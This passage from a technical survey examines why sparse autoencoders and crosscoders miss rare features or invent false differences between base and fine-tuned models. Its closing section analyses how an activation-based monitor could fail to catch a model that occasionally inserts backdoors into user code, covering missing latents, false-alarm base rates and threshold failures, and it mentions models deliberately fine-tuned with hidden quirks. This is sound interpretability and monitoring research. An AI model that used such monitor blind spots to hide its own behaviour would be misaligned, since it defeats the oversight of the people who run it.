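The common feature has a large advantage over the rare one in every column. This advantage grows from about 120-fold with λ = 1 to 400-fold with no penalty, because the common feature is also the weaker one and shrinkage affects it more. A smaller λ therefore helps weak features but can put rare ones at a slightly greater disadvantage.

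Feature splitting can use up new latents, which limits how much adding them helps recover rare features. Suppose the common feature has two equally frequent variants, which differ by a component of strength 1 that points in opposite directions in the two. Replacing the feature's single latent with one latent per variant lowers the L1 objective by a further 0.0026, about 65 times the gain from giving the extra latent to the rare feature.

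Suppose all features are equally strong and the frequency of the r-th most common one is proportional to 1/r, a pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. If splitting didn't happen, a dictionary with n latents would cover the n most common features, and the rarest of these would have a frequency proportional to 1/n. Covering features ten times rarer would take ten times as many latents.

This fits what Templeton and colleagues saw in 2024, as reported in *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024). Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. They suggested that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary with a billion latents.

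It is hard to check whether a wide dictionary contains a given concept, because the more latents it has, the more likely one is to match the concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained autoencoders matched human labels better as their dictionaries grew, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder from that of a trained one of the same size. The risk of chance matches is greater for rare concepts, which have few positive examples to test a latent on.

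### Dead latents

The number of latents available to learn features is often much smaller than the dictionary's nominal size, because many are dead. A dead latent is off on every input, so it gets no gradient and training has no direct way to revive it.

In Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, the share of dead latents rose with dictionary size, from about 2% of 1 million latents to 35% of 4 million and 65% of 34 million. The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents.

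A latent was counted as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. A perfect latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have a 99% chance of being counted as dead. Most dead latents are probably useless, but this test can't distinguish useless latents from those for very rare concepts.

### Slow learning and too few examples

Even a live latent learns a rare feature slowly, because the average gradient pulling its direction towards the feature is proportional to how often the feature occurs.

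Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, analyse this for latents that are either on or off. Hold the codes for a batch of inputs fixed, and let D* be the dictionary that reconstructs that batch best. Let E be the matrix that records how often each pair of latents is on together, with the latents' own firing frequencies on its diagonal. Under ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, the dictionary moves at the rate

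−η(D − D*)E.

If a latent fires with frequency p and never fires together with others, the error in its direction decays as e^(−ηpt) after time t, so halving its frequency doubles the time needed to learn it. In general, the ratio of the slowest to the fastest learning time in the dictionary is at least the ratio of the highest to the lowest latent frequency. In SynthSAEBench, frequencies range from 40% to 0.05%, so the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest.

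The paper's remedy is the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution instead of how much it changes the parameters. This method multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix like E, computed from the model's predicted frequencies of latents being on. By the theorem, if this matrix equals E, the dictionary moves at the rate −η(D − D*), and every error shrinks equally fast regardless of frequency. If the two matrices differ by at most a small fraction ε, the guaranteed rate falls only to 1 − ε times that.

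Most SAEs train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which partly compensates for the difference in learning speed. In a simplified analysis with known codes and fixed step sizes, Vafaii and colleagues show that the gap between the slowest and fastest directions is still at least the square root of the ratio of frequencies, or about 28 in SynthSAEBench.

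Faster learning doesn't make a rare feature appear more often, though. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears in only one of every 244 batches of 4,096 tokens, and D* contains no information about it in the other 243.

A rare feature's direction is hard to estimate because there are few examples to average. Suppose the feature has strength 10, and the rest of each activation vector has length 30 and points in a random direction. Averaging k vectors that contain the feature reduces the random part to 30/√k. The average then has a cosine similarity with the true direction of 0.32 for one occurrence, 0.73 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. If the feature occurs once per million tokens, collecting a hundred occurrences takes 100 million tokens. Even this is optimistic, because we would need to know already which inputs contain the feature.

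### How well different designs detect rare features

Vafaii and colleagues built BeFOND, a tool that learns using the natural gradient and has no encoder. For each input, it starts with a low probability that each latent is on, then repeatedly revises these probabilities, discounting evidence that other active latents already explain.

The test on SynthSAEBench used 16,384 latents, one for each true feature, and about 200 million training examples. The table gives the match between learned and true directions and the F1 score for the rarest quarter of features. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and a perfect score is 1.

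| Design | Match of directions | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 149 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK, modified training | 0.81 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified training | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified training | 0.84 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
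| Mean-field inference with Adam | 0.78 | 0.73 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

(The rows with modified training come from one run each and the others from three. Mean-field inference also revises its codes repeatedly for each input, but learns its dictionary with Adam.)

With the original training recipes, the autoencoder trained with the old L1 penalty detected rare features better than any of the three newer encoder-based designs. Dead latents probably explain much of this. Half of the JumpReLU autoencoder's latents were dead, so at most half of the features could have their own latent.

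Changing the autoencoders' training recipe made a bigger difference than changing the penalty. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka, the modified recipe resets inactive latents to point towards whatever the reconstruction is missing. For BatchTopK, it reserves a place for each latent's strongest activation in every batch during the first 90% of training. All three modified recipes also lower the learning rate near the end and use a different target L0, so the improvement isn't due to revived latents alone. The L1 autoencoder didn't get equivalent changes, so we don't know how it would have compared.

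No ranking of penalties for rare features seems to hold across data sets. In the sweep over firing frequencies by Choi and colleagues, L1 recovered much worse directions than TopK when frequencies were most unequal. The ranking can also change with dictionary size. When Vafaii and colleagues used only 4,096 latents for the same 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, L1 had no dead latents but matched directions less well than JumpReLU (0.60 compared with 0.74), so keeping latents alive is not enough to make them accurate.

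The natural gradient itself seems to speed up learning a lot. BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.28 on rare features after 1,000 updates. Two versions with ordinary gradients scored lower even after 100,000 updates, although each version had its own settings. But matching pursuit, which subtracts each selected latent's contribution before choosing the next, scored 0.82 without BeFOND's learning rule, so better inference on each input can produce much of the improvement.

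These features are only mildly rare. The rarest occurs once in 2,000 inputs, so the training data contained it about 100,000 times. Some of the modified recipes would probably work badly for much rarer features. The JumpReLU recipe treats a latent as inactive if it hasn't fired for 1,000 updates, or about a million examples. A correct latent for a one-in-a-million feature would have a 36% chance of not firing for that long and being reset. Under the Matryoshka recipe, where the limit is only 100 updates, the chance is 90%. Reserving a place in every batch instead makes such a latent fire about a thousand times as often as it should.

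On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND also did well in tests of how accurately a single latent can identify a labelled concept. With 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens, it reached an accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for both the best encoder-based autoencoder trained on the same data and a Gemma Scope autoencoder of equal width. Its accuracy kept improving as the dictionary grew, rising by 1.8 percentage points between 16,384 and 524,288 latents, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka gained about 0.6. The differences were smaller when the classifier could use five latents.

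BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope autoencoder, which had trained on 8 billion tokens, after about 6 million. This is weak evidence about rare features. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would have appeared about six times by then, so the benchmark must depend mostly on more common ones. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to process the same data.

### Interference raises the bar for rare features

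The gain formula at the start assumes that the autoencoder can detect when a feature is present. Under superposition, its input is often ambiguous, and the feature's frequency then affects how strong the evidence for its presence needs to be.

Suppose a feature always has strength m when present, and interference from other features adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the encoder's measurement z. Turning the latent on reduces the average error only if the feature is more likely to be present than absent. By Bayes' rule, that is true when

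z > m/2 + (σ²/m)·ln((1 − p)/p).

For m = 4 and σ = 1, the result depends heavily on p:

| Firing frequency | Best cut-off | Occurrences missed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.1 | 3% |
| 0.05% | 3.9 | 46% |
| 0.0001% | 5.5 | 93% |

These numbers are close to those in SynthSAEBench. With about 36 features of strength 4 to 5 active in 768 dimensions, interference along a typical direction has a standard deviation of about 1. An encoder that only measures x along each feature's direction should therefore miss nearly half the occurrences of the rarest features, even with a perfect dictionary. A trained encoder can do somewhat better by learning to cancel the most predictable interference.

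The penalty has very little to do with why rare features are missed. An L0 penalty of 1 would raise all three cut-offs by the same 0.06. Reducing the interference does help, and matching pursuit and BeFOND do this by subtracting what other latents have already explained. Rare features are also seldom missed if they are strong. At a strength of 10, even a one-in-a-million feature has a best cut-off of 6.4 and almost never falls below it.

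BeFOND has the same kind of cut-off, since each latent starts with a prior probability and needs more evidence to turn on if that probability is low. By itself, this would make rare features harder to recover. But Vafaii and colleagues start each update from the probabilities the last one produced, so the evidence is counted every time and the original prior only once. Over the 200 updates they use for testing, a low prior gradually loses its influence.

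### A penalty that depends on activity

Some penalties do treat rare features differently. Chaudhry and colleagues designed the adaptive elastic net autoencoder to reduce the number of dead latents without resetting them. It minimises

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ₁·Σ wᵢhᵢ + λ₂‖h‖².

The last term makes the best code stable when latents are nearly identical. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, with the weights fixed, the best code changes by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the change in x. They use λ₂ = 0.0001 on Llama 3.1 8B, which gives a loose limit of about 35 times.

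The weights wᵢ adapt the idea of the adaptive lasso to streaming data. For each latent, the method keeps a running average a of its strength over all inputs, counting zeros. It also computes a reference value, a_ref, which is the mean of these averages for the most active 5% of latents. The weight is

w = (a_ref/(a + 0.00001))^γ,

limited to between 0.01 and 10. On Llama, γ is 0.5.

Suppose a_ref is 0.01, and a latent fires with strength 5 on one token in ten million. Its average strength is 0.0000005, so the formula gives a weight of 31, which the limit reduces to 10. A latent whose average equals the reference gets a weight of 1. Rare latents therefore get the highest penalty, and the strength threshold rises from λ₁ to 10λ₁. For the rare feature in the first table, with strength 10 and λ₁ = 1, the gain from a latent would fall to zero.

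The paper is inconsistent about which latents receive larger penalties. In discussing the Pythia results and in an appendix on the mechanism, it says that highly active latents do, which makes room for underused ones. But in the definition of the weights and the theoretical sections, the weights are near the maximum for inactive latents and small for active ones. The formula supports the second account.

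A rare concept has a low running average even when the estimate is exact. Averaging over tens of millions of tokens therefore doesn't solve the problem, though according to the appendix it keeps the averages for rare concepts from wrongly decaying to zero. A warm-up period, which gives all latents equal weights for the first 4,000 training steps, only delays the effect.

Even so, the method usually left fewer latents dead than TopK did:

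| Model | L0 (approx.) | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

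The comparison favors the new adaptive autoencoders, because the TopK autoencoders were trained without the extra loss term normally used to revive dead latents. The adaptive autoencoders also reconstructed the activations less well at every setting. At an L0 of about 32 on Llama, they had nearly four times as many live latents as the TopK autoencoders but explained less than half as much of the variance.

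None of these experiments tested whether the additional live latents represent rare features. Chaudhry and colleagues' synthetic data couldn't have shown this, because all 1,024 features were equally common. They suspect that some latents in very wide dictionaries stay inactive because training ends before they have seen enough examples of highly specialised features. If so, no choice of weights could fix the problem, because the cause is a shortage of data.

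### Changing the data instead of the penalty

If features are missed because they are rare, an obvious solution is to make them more common in the training data. Muhamed and colleagues do this with what they call specialised sparse autoencoders. They start with a few examples from a domain of interest, retrieve similar texts from a large corpus, and continue training an existing autoencoder on those texts with the usual L1 objective.

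The gain formula shows why this should work. Suppose the rare feature from the first table occurs once in a thousand tokens of the selected text instead of once in a million. With the penalty unchanged at λ = 1, the gain from giving it a latent rises from 0.00004 to 0.04, which is more than the common feature's 0.005.

Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to select 13.9 million tokens of web text, then trained a Gemma autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the selection. They measured coverage roughly, counting a word as covered if it was among the ten words that some latent most strongly promoted in the model's output. The specialised autoencoder covered considerably more of the rare words in physics papers than one further trained on general text. At the same L0, it also did less damage to the language model's predictions on physics text. Selecting texts by similarity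 of meaning worked better than matching keywords, especially when the test data came in a different format.

A second experiment tested whether the new latents were useful, much like the SAEBench test that removes gender from a profession classifier. Here the training data contained only male professors and female nurses, and the researchers measured accuracy separately for male and female members of each profession:

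| Autoencoder | Accuracy, worst group | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialisation helped most when the dictionary was too small for the task. With the full 32,768 latents, its advantage almost disappeared after the classifier was retrained. Gender is also not a rare concept in ordinary text, so the result is better evidence that training on relevant data improves a dictionary for that domain than that specialisation recovers rare features.

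Muhamed and colleagues also change how the objective combines inputs. Instead of the average loss, they minimise the tilted loss

(1/t)·ln(average of e^(tL)),

where L is the loss on one input. A t close to zero gives the ordinary average, and a very large t gives the maximum. With t = 0.1, a single input with a loss of 50 among 999 inputs with a loss of 1 receives 12% of the total weight in the gradient, compared with 0.1% in an ordinary average.

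Tilting gives more weight to inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, whatever the reason. A rare feature benefits only if it is strong enough that missing it causes a large error, so tilting doesn't help with features that are both rare and weak. It also gives extra weight to inputs that are merely noisy.

In a small test on a model trained on children's stories, tilting reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare words but slightly raised the average error. The autoencoder had only 64 latents, with 16 active at a time, so its code was not very sparse. In the physics experiment, tilting made the specialised autoencoder cover a larger share of rare words, and a language model's descriptions of its latents predicted their activity more accurately. But the latents also fired more broadly, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as trading some precise control over individual concepts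 for detecting more of them. Large values of t can also make training slow and numerically unstable.

Selecting data and using the tilt can both help without changing the sparsity penalty. But selecting data requires examples of the domain to start with, and the results depend on how well those examples represent it. It doesn't make a rare feature more common if nobody thought to sample that feature's domain.

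## Can the penalty create false differences between two models?

Researchers can look for unexpected features by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into something more specific, such as a chat assistant. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so most features probably survive it, and the list of new ones should be fairly short. But the sparsity penalty can make features the model already had look new.

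### One code for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool for such comparisons, the crosscoder. It is a sparse autoencoder that takes in both models' activations on the same text and computes a single code h. Each model has its own dictionary for turning this code back into activations. If x and D belong to the base model and x′ and D′ to the fine-tuned one, the objective is

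½‖x − Dh‖² + ½‖x′ − D′h‖² + λ·Σ hⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖),

where dⱼ and d′ⱼ are latent j's directions in the two models.

The comparison relies on the lengths of the directions, so they aren't fixed at length one as in an ordinary SAE. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, its direction in the base model should shrink to zero. A latent that is equally useful for both models should have two directions of similar length.

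Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each model. The model-specific groups had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents each. Most of the model-specific latents were hard to interpret.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, ‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this sum encourages model-specific latents. A more obvious choice, √(‖dⱼ‖² + ‖d′ⱼ‖²), which is the length of the two directions stacked into one long vector, doesn't produce them. However, the sum can also produce model-specific latents for features that both models have.

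### Two ways to get a false difference

*Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the penalty can create false differences between models. In one, called Complete Shrinkage, the penalty reduces a latent's base-model direction to zero even though the base model contains the feature.

Suppose a feature has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model, its direction is perpendicular to all others, and λ = 1. The objective splits into a separate problem for each model, and soft thresholding subtracts λ from each strength, stopping at zero. The chat model's reconstruction contains the feature at strength 2 and the base model's at zero, so the feature looks new in the chat model. With the stacked penalty, the strengths would be 2.04 and 0.61, which preserves the true ratio.

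Over a whole data set, the base direction disappears if the feature's average strength in the base model is at most λ. This average is taken over the inputs on which the latent fires, weighted by how strongly it fires. So a feature that has strength 5 when it occurs in the base model can still disappear from that model's dictionary if it occurs on only a tenth of those inputs and no other latent represents it.

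The second error, Latent Decoupling, splits one shared concept between two latents. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models. Sometimes both models activate it, with strength s, and sometimes only one does. An ideal dictionary has three latents, one for each of these cases. Another dictionary has just two, one that reconstructs the concept in the base model and one that does so in the chat model:

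| Dictionary | Active latents when both models use the concept | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Three latents | 1 | 2λs |
| Two latents | 2 | 2λs |

Both dictionaries reconstruct everything equally well, so their L1 objective is the same. The two-latent version leaves room for another latent, which could make it better when the dictionary is full. A count of active latents favours the three-latent version.

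### Testing 3,176 supposedly new latents

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They called a latent "chat-only" if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 of these, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134.

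To find out how many were genuine, they took each latent's activations and chat direction and calculated how much to scale them to best match some target. They did this for both models and divided the base model's scaling factor by the chat model's. Two targets gave two ratios:

- The error ratio uses the part of the activations that the other latents fail to reconstruct. A high value indicates Complete Shrinkage. In the example with strengths 3 and 0.9, it is 0.3, the true ratio.
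- The reconstruction ratio uses the reconstruction itself. A high value indicates Latent Decoupling, because other latents are already representing the concept in the base model.

Minder and colleagues treated a chat-only latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. They also counted the latents with both ratios below the same cut-off:

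| Cut-off for both ratios | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

By Minder and colleagues' criterion, therefore, at most 982 of the 3,176 L1 latents can be genuine, and at least 13 are. The lowest cut-off is probably too strict, because interactions with other latents usually give even a genuine latent a reconstruction ratio above zero. The BatchTopK column includes many latents outside the 134 chat-only ones. When they compared 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, BatchTopK still had more genuine ones at every cut-off.

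Some of the false latents had an obvious counterpart. In 109 cases, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text. The models therefore seem to differ in where they use the concept, but the concept itself isn't new. These pairs include only 3% of the chat-only latents, so such close counterparts can't explain most of the failures.

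The same problem appeared in other pairs of models. In this table, "false" means that a latent had a ratio above 0.6:

| Fine-tuning | L1: specific latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | none to test |
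| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none to test |

For chat training, BatchTopK is clearly more reliable. In the last two rows, it found no differences, so its lack of false differences there is less encouraging.

### Do the remaining latents matter?

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations and replaced selected latents' contributions with their chat versions. They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far its predictions were from the real chat model's, using the KL divergence (zero means identical predictions). They used 3,176 latents from each crosscoder and ranked them by how much longer the chat direction was than the base direction:

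| Latents replaced | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Top half of the ranking | 0.241 | 0.230 |
| Bottom half of the ranking | 0.242 | 0.267 |

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the latents that looked more specific to the chat model did more to reproduce its behaviour. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by how chat-specific they looked made no difference, and over the first nine tokens of a response the lower half of the ranking did better. Ranking the L1 latents by the two ratios instead largely fixed this.

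Replacing every latent closed 59% of the gap with either crosscoder. The penalty therefore had little effect on how much of the difference between the models was captured, but it changed which latents appeared to be responsible. A researcher looking for what chat training had added to Gemma would have found thousands of latents with one crosscoder, most of them false, and about a hundred with the other, most of them genuine. Neither number is a count of the concepts that training added, because both depend on the cut-off and on how the dictionary divides concepts.

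Many of the BatchTopK latents also had clear meanings. Some responded to false statements by the user, requests for summaries, or personal questions to the model. One responded strongly to a question about building a bomb but not to a question based on a stereotype, and another did the reverse. Artificially activating either of these two made the model begin its answer to "How do I make cheese?" with a refusal, citing safety in one case and stereotypes in the other.

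The L1 crosscoder also contained meaningful latents, but they were hard to find. Minder and colleagues list five, including one for questions about Gemma itself. When latents are ranked by difference in length, these five fall between 1,963rd and 3,143rd out of 3,176, so someone reading from the top would probably have stopped before reaching them.

### What BatchTopK does not solve

A crosscoder favours shared features with either sparsity method. By the formula in the previous section, giving a latent to a feature that is equally strong in both models lowers the L1 objective by p(m − λ)², twice as much as giving one to a feature found in only one model. When latents are scarce, a model-specific feature has to be stronger or more frequent than a shared one to get a latent.

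Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use this to explain why the model-specific latents in their L1 crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. In artificial data, model-specific latents fired unusually often when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450.

BatchTopK's selection rule adds to this preference because it ranks latents by the sum of their strengths in the two models. A feature with strength 3 in both models scores 6, so it ranks above a new feature with strength 5 in the chat model alone. But keeping the new feature would reduce the total error by 12.5, compared with 9 for the shared one. Minder and colleagues tried ranking latents by the length of their stacked directions, which would keep the new feature in this example, but this did not increase the number of genuine chat-specific latents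 they found. Selecting latents separately for each model produced more chat-only latents, but also more Latent Decoupling.

A crosscoder can also leave important differences out of its code. In a follow-up, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found that the crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap in predictions, but so did the part of the difference that it failed to reconstruct. (The two can add up to more than 100% because their effects on the predictions overlap.)

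They had more success with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder trained on x′ − x, the difference between the two models' activations. Features that are identical in both models cancel out, so they don't compete for latents. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and a version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies a similar approach to the model's computations, training latents to represent only what fine-tuning changed in the MLP layers. This method can only compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself.

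*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used a BatchTopK crosscoder to compare two unrelated models with different architectures and did not find the three clear groups that Lindsey and colleagues had seen. This is consistent with the L1 penalty having partly created those groups, but the models in the two studies were so different that the penalty may not be the reason for the different results.

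### Narrow fine-tuning

Features are even easier to miss when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in only one area. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that such changes contribute little to the reconstruction error, so BatchTopK spends its budget on shared features. Their design keeps BatchTopK but adds a loss on the difference between the models:

‖(x′ − x) − (D′ − D)h‖².

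Omitting a feature of strength m that exists only in the fine-tuned model normally adds ½m² to the error. If the new loss has a weight of 1, the omission adds 1.5m². Omitting a feature that is equally strong in both models still adds m², because the feature cancels out of the difference. The design also reserves 20% of the latents for shared features and excludes those latents from the new loss. Some of the training text is the two models' own responses to general prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

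Kassem and colleagues tested the design on ten models deliberately trained to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a secret word that the model gives hints about but doesn't reveal. They examined the three latents that looked most specific to each fine-tuned model. They counted a method as successful if activating or suppressing one of these latents changed the relevant behaviour and the text on which it fired most strongly made sense.

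Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five with k = 200 (the paper gives both numbers) and on four with k = 400. An earlier design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which reserves some latents for shared features and penalises them less, succeeded on six.

These results are good evidence that the method can find a change, but weaker evidence about false differences. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they mean that the method never failed to find a relevant latent. In most of the models, only the top-ranked latent had a consistent effect, so the other two candidates were misleading.

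They also compared two identical copies of a Llama model and correctly found no model-specific latents. However, identical copies cannot produce Complete Shrinkage, which happens when a feature is stronger in one model than in the other. A stricter test would use models that share a feature at different strengths.

Even a latent that passes the behavioural tests may not represent something new. Three kinds of narrow training, including one on bad medical advice, made models behave badly in general. Activating the relevant latent's direction in the original model made it behave badly too. So fine-tuning seems to have made the model use a direction it could already respond to, even though the crosscoder had labelled the latent as specific to the fine-tuned model.

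## Would these tools reveal a rare but dangerous behaviour?

Suppose that a language model very occasionally does something dangerous, such as adding a backdoor to a user's code, and that its activations contain a distinctive feature whenever it does. A monitor built on a sparse autoencoder catches this behaviour only if five conditions hold:

1. The autoencoder's training data contain the feature.
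2. The autoencoder has a latent for it.
3. The latent fires when the behaviour occurs.
4. The activation is strong enough to pass the alarm's threshold.
5. Someone knows what the latent means.

If the dictionary has no latent for the behaviour, or nobody has labelled that latent correctly, the monitor misses every occurrence. Otherwise, whether the latent fires above the threshold can vary between occurrences, so a recurring behaviour gives the monitor several chances. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the dictionary has a suitable latent, a 50% chance that someone has labelled it correctly, and a 60% chance that it passes the threshold each time. The chance of catching a single occurrence is then 15%. With ten occurrences, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 25%, and further occurrences add almost nothing. Even 25% assumes that the threshold misses are independent, but absorption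 can stop a latent from firing on the same kind of case every time.

### Eighty examples in 8 billion tokens

A feature that is active on one token in 100 million will be active on about 80 tokens in an autoencoder's training set of 8 billion. If the behaviour typically lasts for 20 tokens, those 80 tokens come from only about four episodes.

The number of episodes matters because tokens from the same episode share much of their context. In the earlier calculation, a feature of strength 10 was added to a random remainder of length 30. Averaging 80 independent examples would give a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the feature's true direction. If the remainder were identical for all tokens within each of the four episodes, the similarity would be only 0.55.

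Training is also unlikely to produce a latent for such a rare feature. By the rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues, a dictionary needs roughly 100 million live latents to have an even chance of including it, about eight times as many as their largest one had. The rule is based on how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appear in text, so it may not apply to behaviours.

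A dictionary can also lack latents for facts that the model can recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Several general latents may still represent a missing concept in combination. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A classifier that reads many latents could use such a combination, but an alarm on one latent could not.

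The training text also matters. Templeton and colleagues' data contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. A behaviour that appears only in such conversations could be fairly common in practice and still be missing from the autoencoder's data.

### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose that one response in a million is dangerous, and that the monitor wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. Among 100 million responses, 100 are dangerous and about 10,000 harmless ones set off the alarm. Even if the monitor catches all 100, only 1% of its alarms are real:

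| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share real, if it catches all 100 | Share real, if it catches 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 50% | 33% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more here than catching more of the dangerous responses. But even if only 1% of alarms are correct, they can still be useful, because they narrow 100 million responses to about 10,100. If a slower check then keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, 90 real and 100 false alarms remain. The slower check can't recover dangerous responses that the first check missed. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes a deployed safety system with this two-stage structure, in which a probe on the model's activations selects conversations for a larger classifier to check.

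Low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million.

### What shrinkage does to an alarm

An L1 penalty lowers activation strengths, but this alone need not make an alarm worse. For a single latent whose feature is perpendicular to all others, a penalty with λ = 1 subtracts 1 from every true strength above 1, which preserves their order. If the ideal alarm goes off at true strengths above 2.5, an alarm that goes off at latent activations above 1.5 therefore responds to the same inputs, with the same detection and false-alarm rates. Anyone who chooses the threshold from the latent's activations on labelled examples makes this correction without needing to know λ.

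Other kinds of alarm do suffer:

- If someone fixes the threshold at 2.5 in advance, or copies it from another dictionary, the alarm misses every occurrence with a true strength between 2.5 and 3.5.
- An alarm might go off when a latent is at least half as strong as the strongest one. True strengths of 1.8 and 3 would set it off, but the code contains 0.8 and 2, which do not.
- A monitor might add up faint evidence over a long response. A hundred tokens with a true strength of 0.8 have a total of 80, but the total in the code is zero. No adjustment to the threshold can recover this.

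Overlap between features can make a single latent activate less on a stronger occurrence of its feature than on a weaker one. For example, an occurrence of strength 2.5 on its own is coded as 1.5, but an occurrence of strength 3 is coded as only 1 if it appears with another strong feature and the two directions have a similarity of −0.5. An alarm set at 1.2 would then catch the weaker occurrence and miss the stronger one.

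An alarm can still fail without the penalty on strength. TopK can drop a feature completely when an input contains enough stronger ones, as shown in the earlier comparison of selection rules.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Researchers often compare directions to judge whether an autoencoder has recovered a feature, and the usual standard is an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Bal tested whether the matching latents also fire, using the toy network from the earlier refitting test. By the usual standard, a TopK autoencoder with four active latents per input had recovered all 22 features that the network represents, and an L1 autoencoder with a similar L0 had recovered 77% of them on average.

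Bal then presented each feature by itself 500 times. For two of the 22 features, the matching latent in the TopK autoencoder never fired, although the similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

This happened because the network had stored each of these features on the same axis as another feature, pointing in the opposite direction, like the two features in the first section that share a single number. Because the measure ignored the sign, the same latent was the closest match for both. But a latent can't be negative, so it fired for one feature and stayed off for the other.

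This is partly a flaw in the measure. A signed similarity would have been close to −1, and a researcher would have known to look for a different latent. Bal also tested only the closest latent for each feature, so the autoencoder may have had another one that pointed in the right direction and fired.

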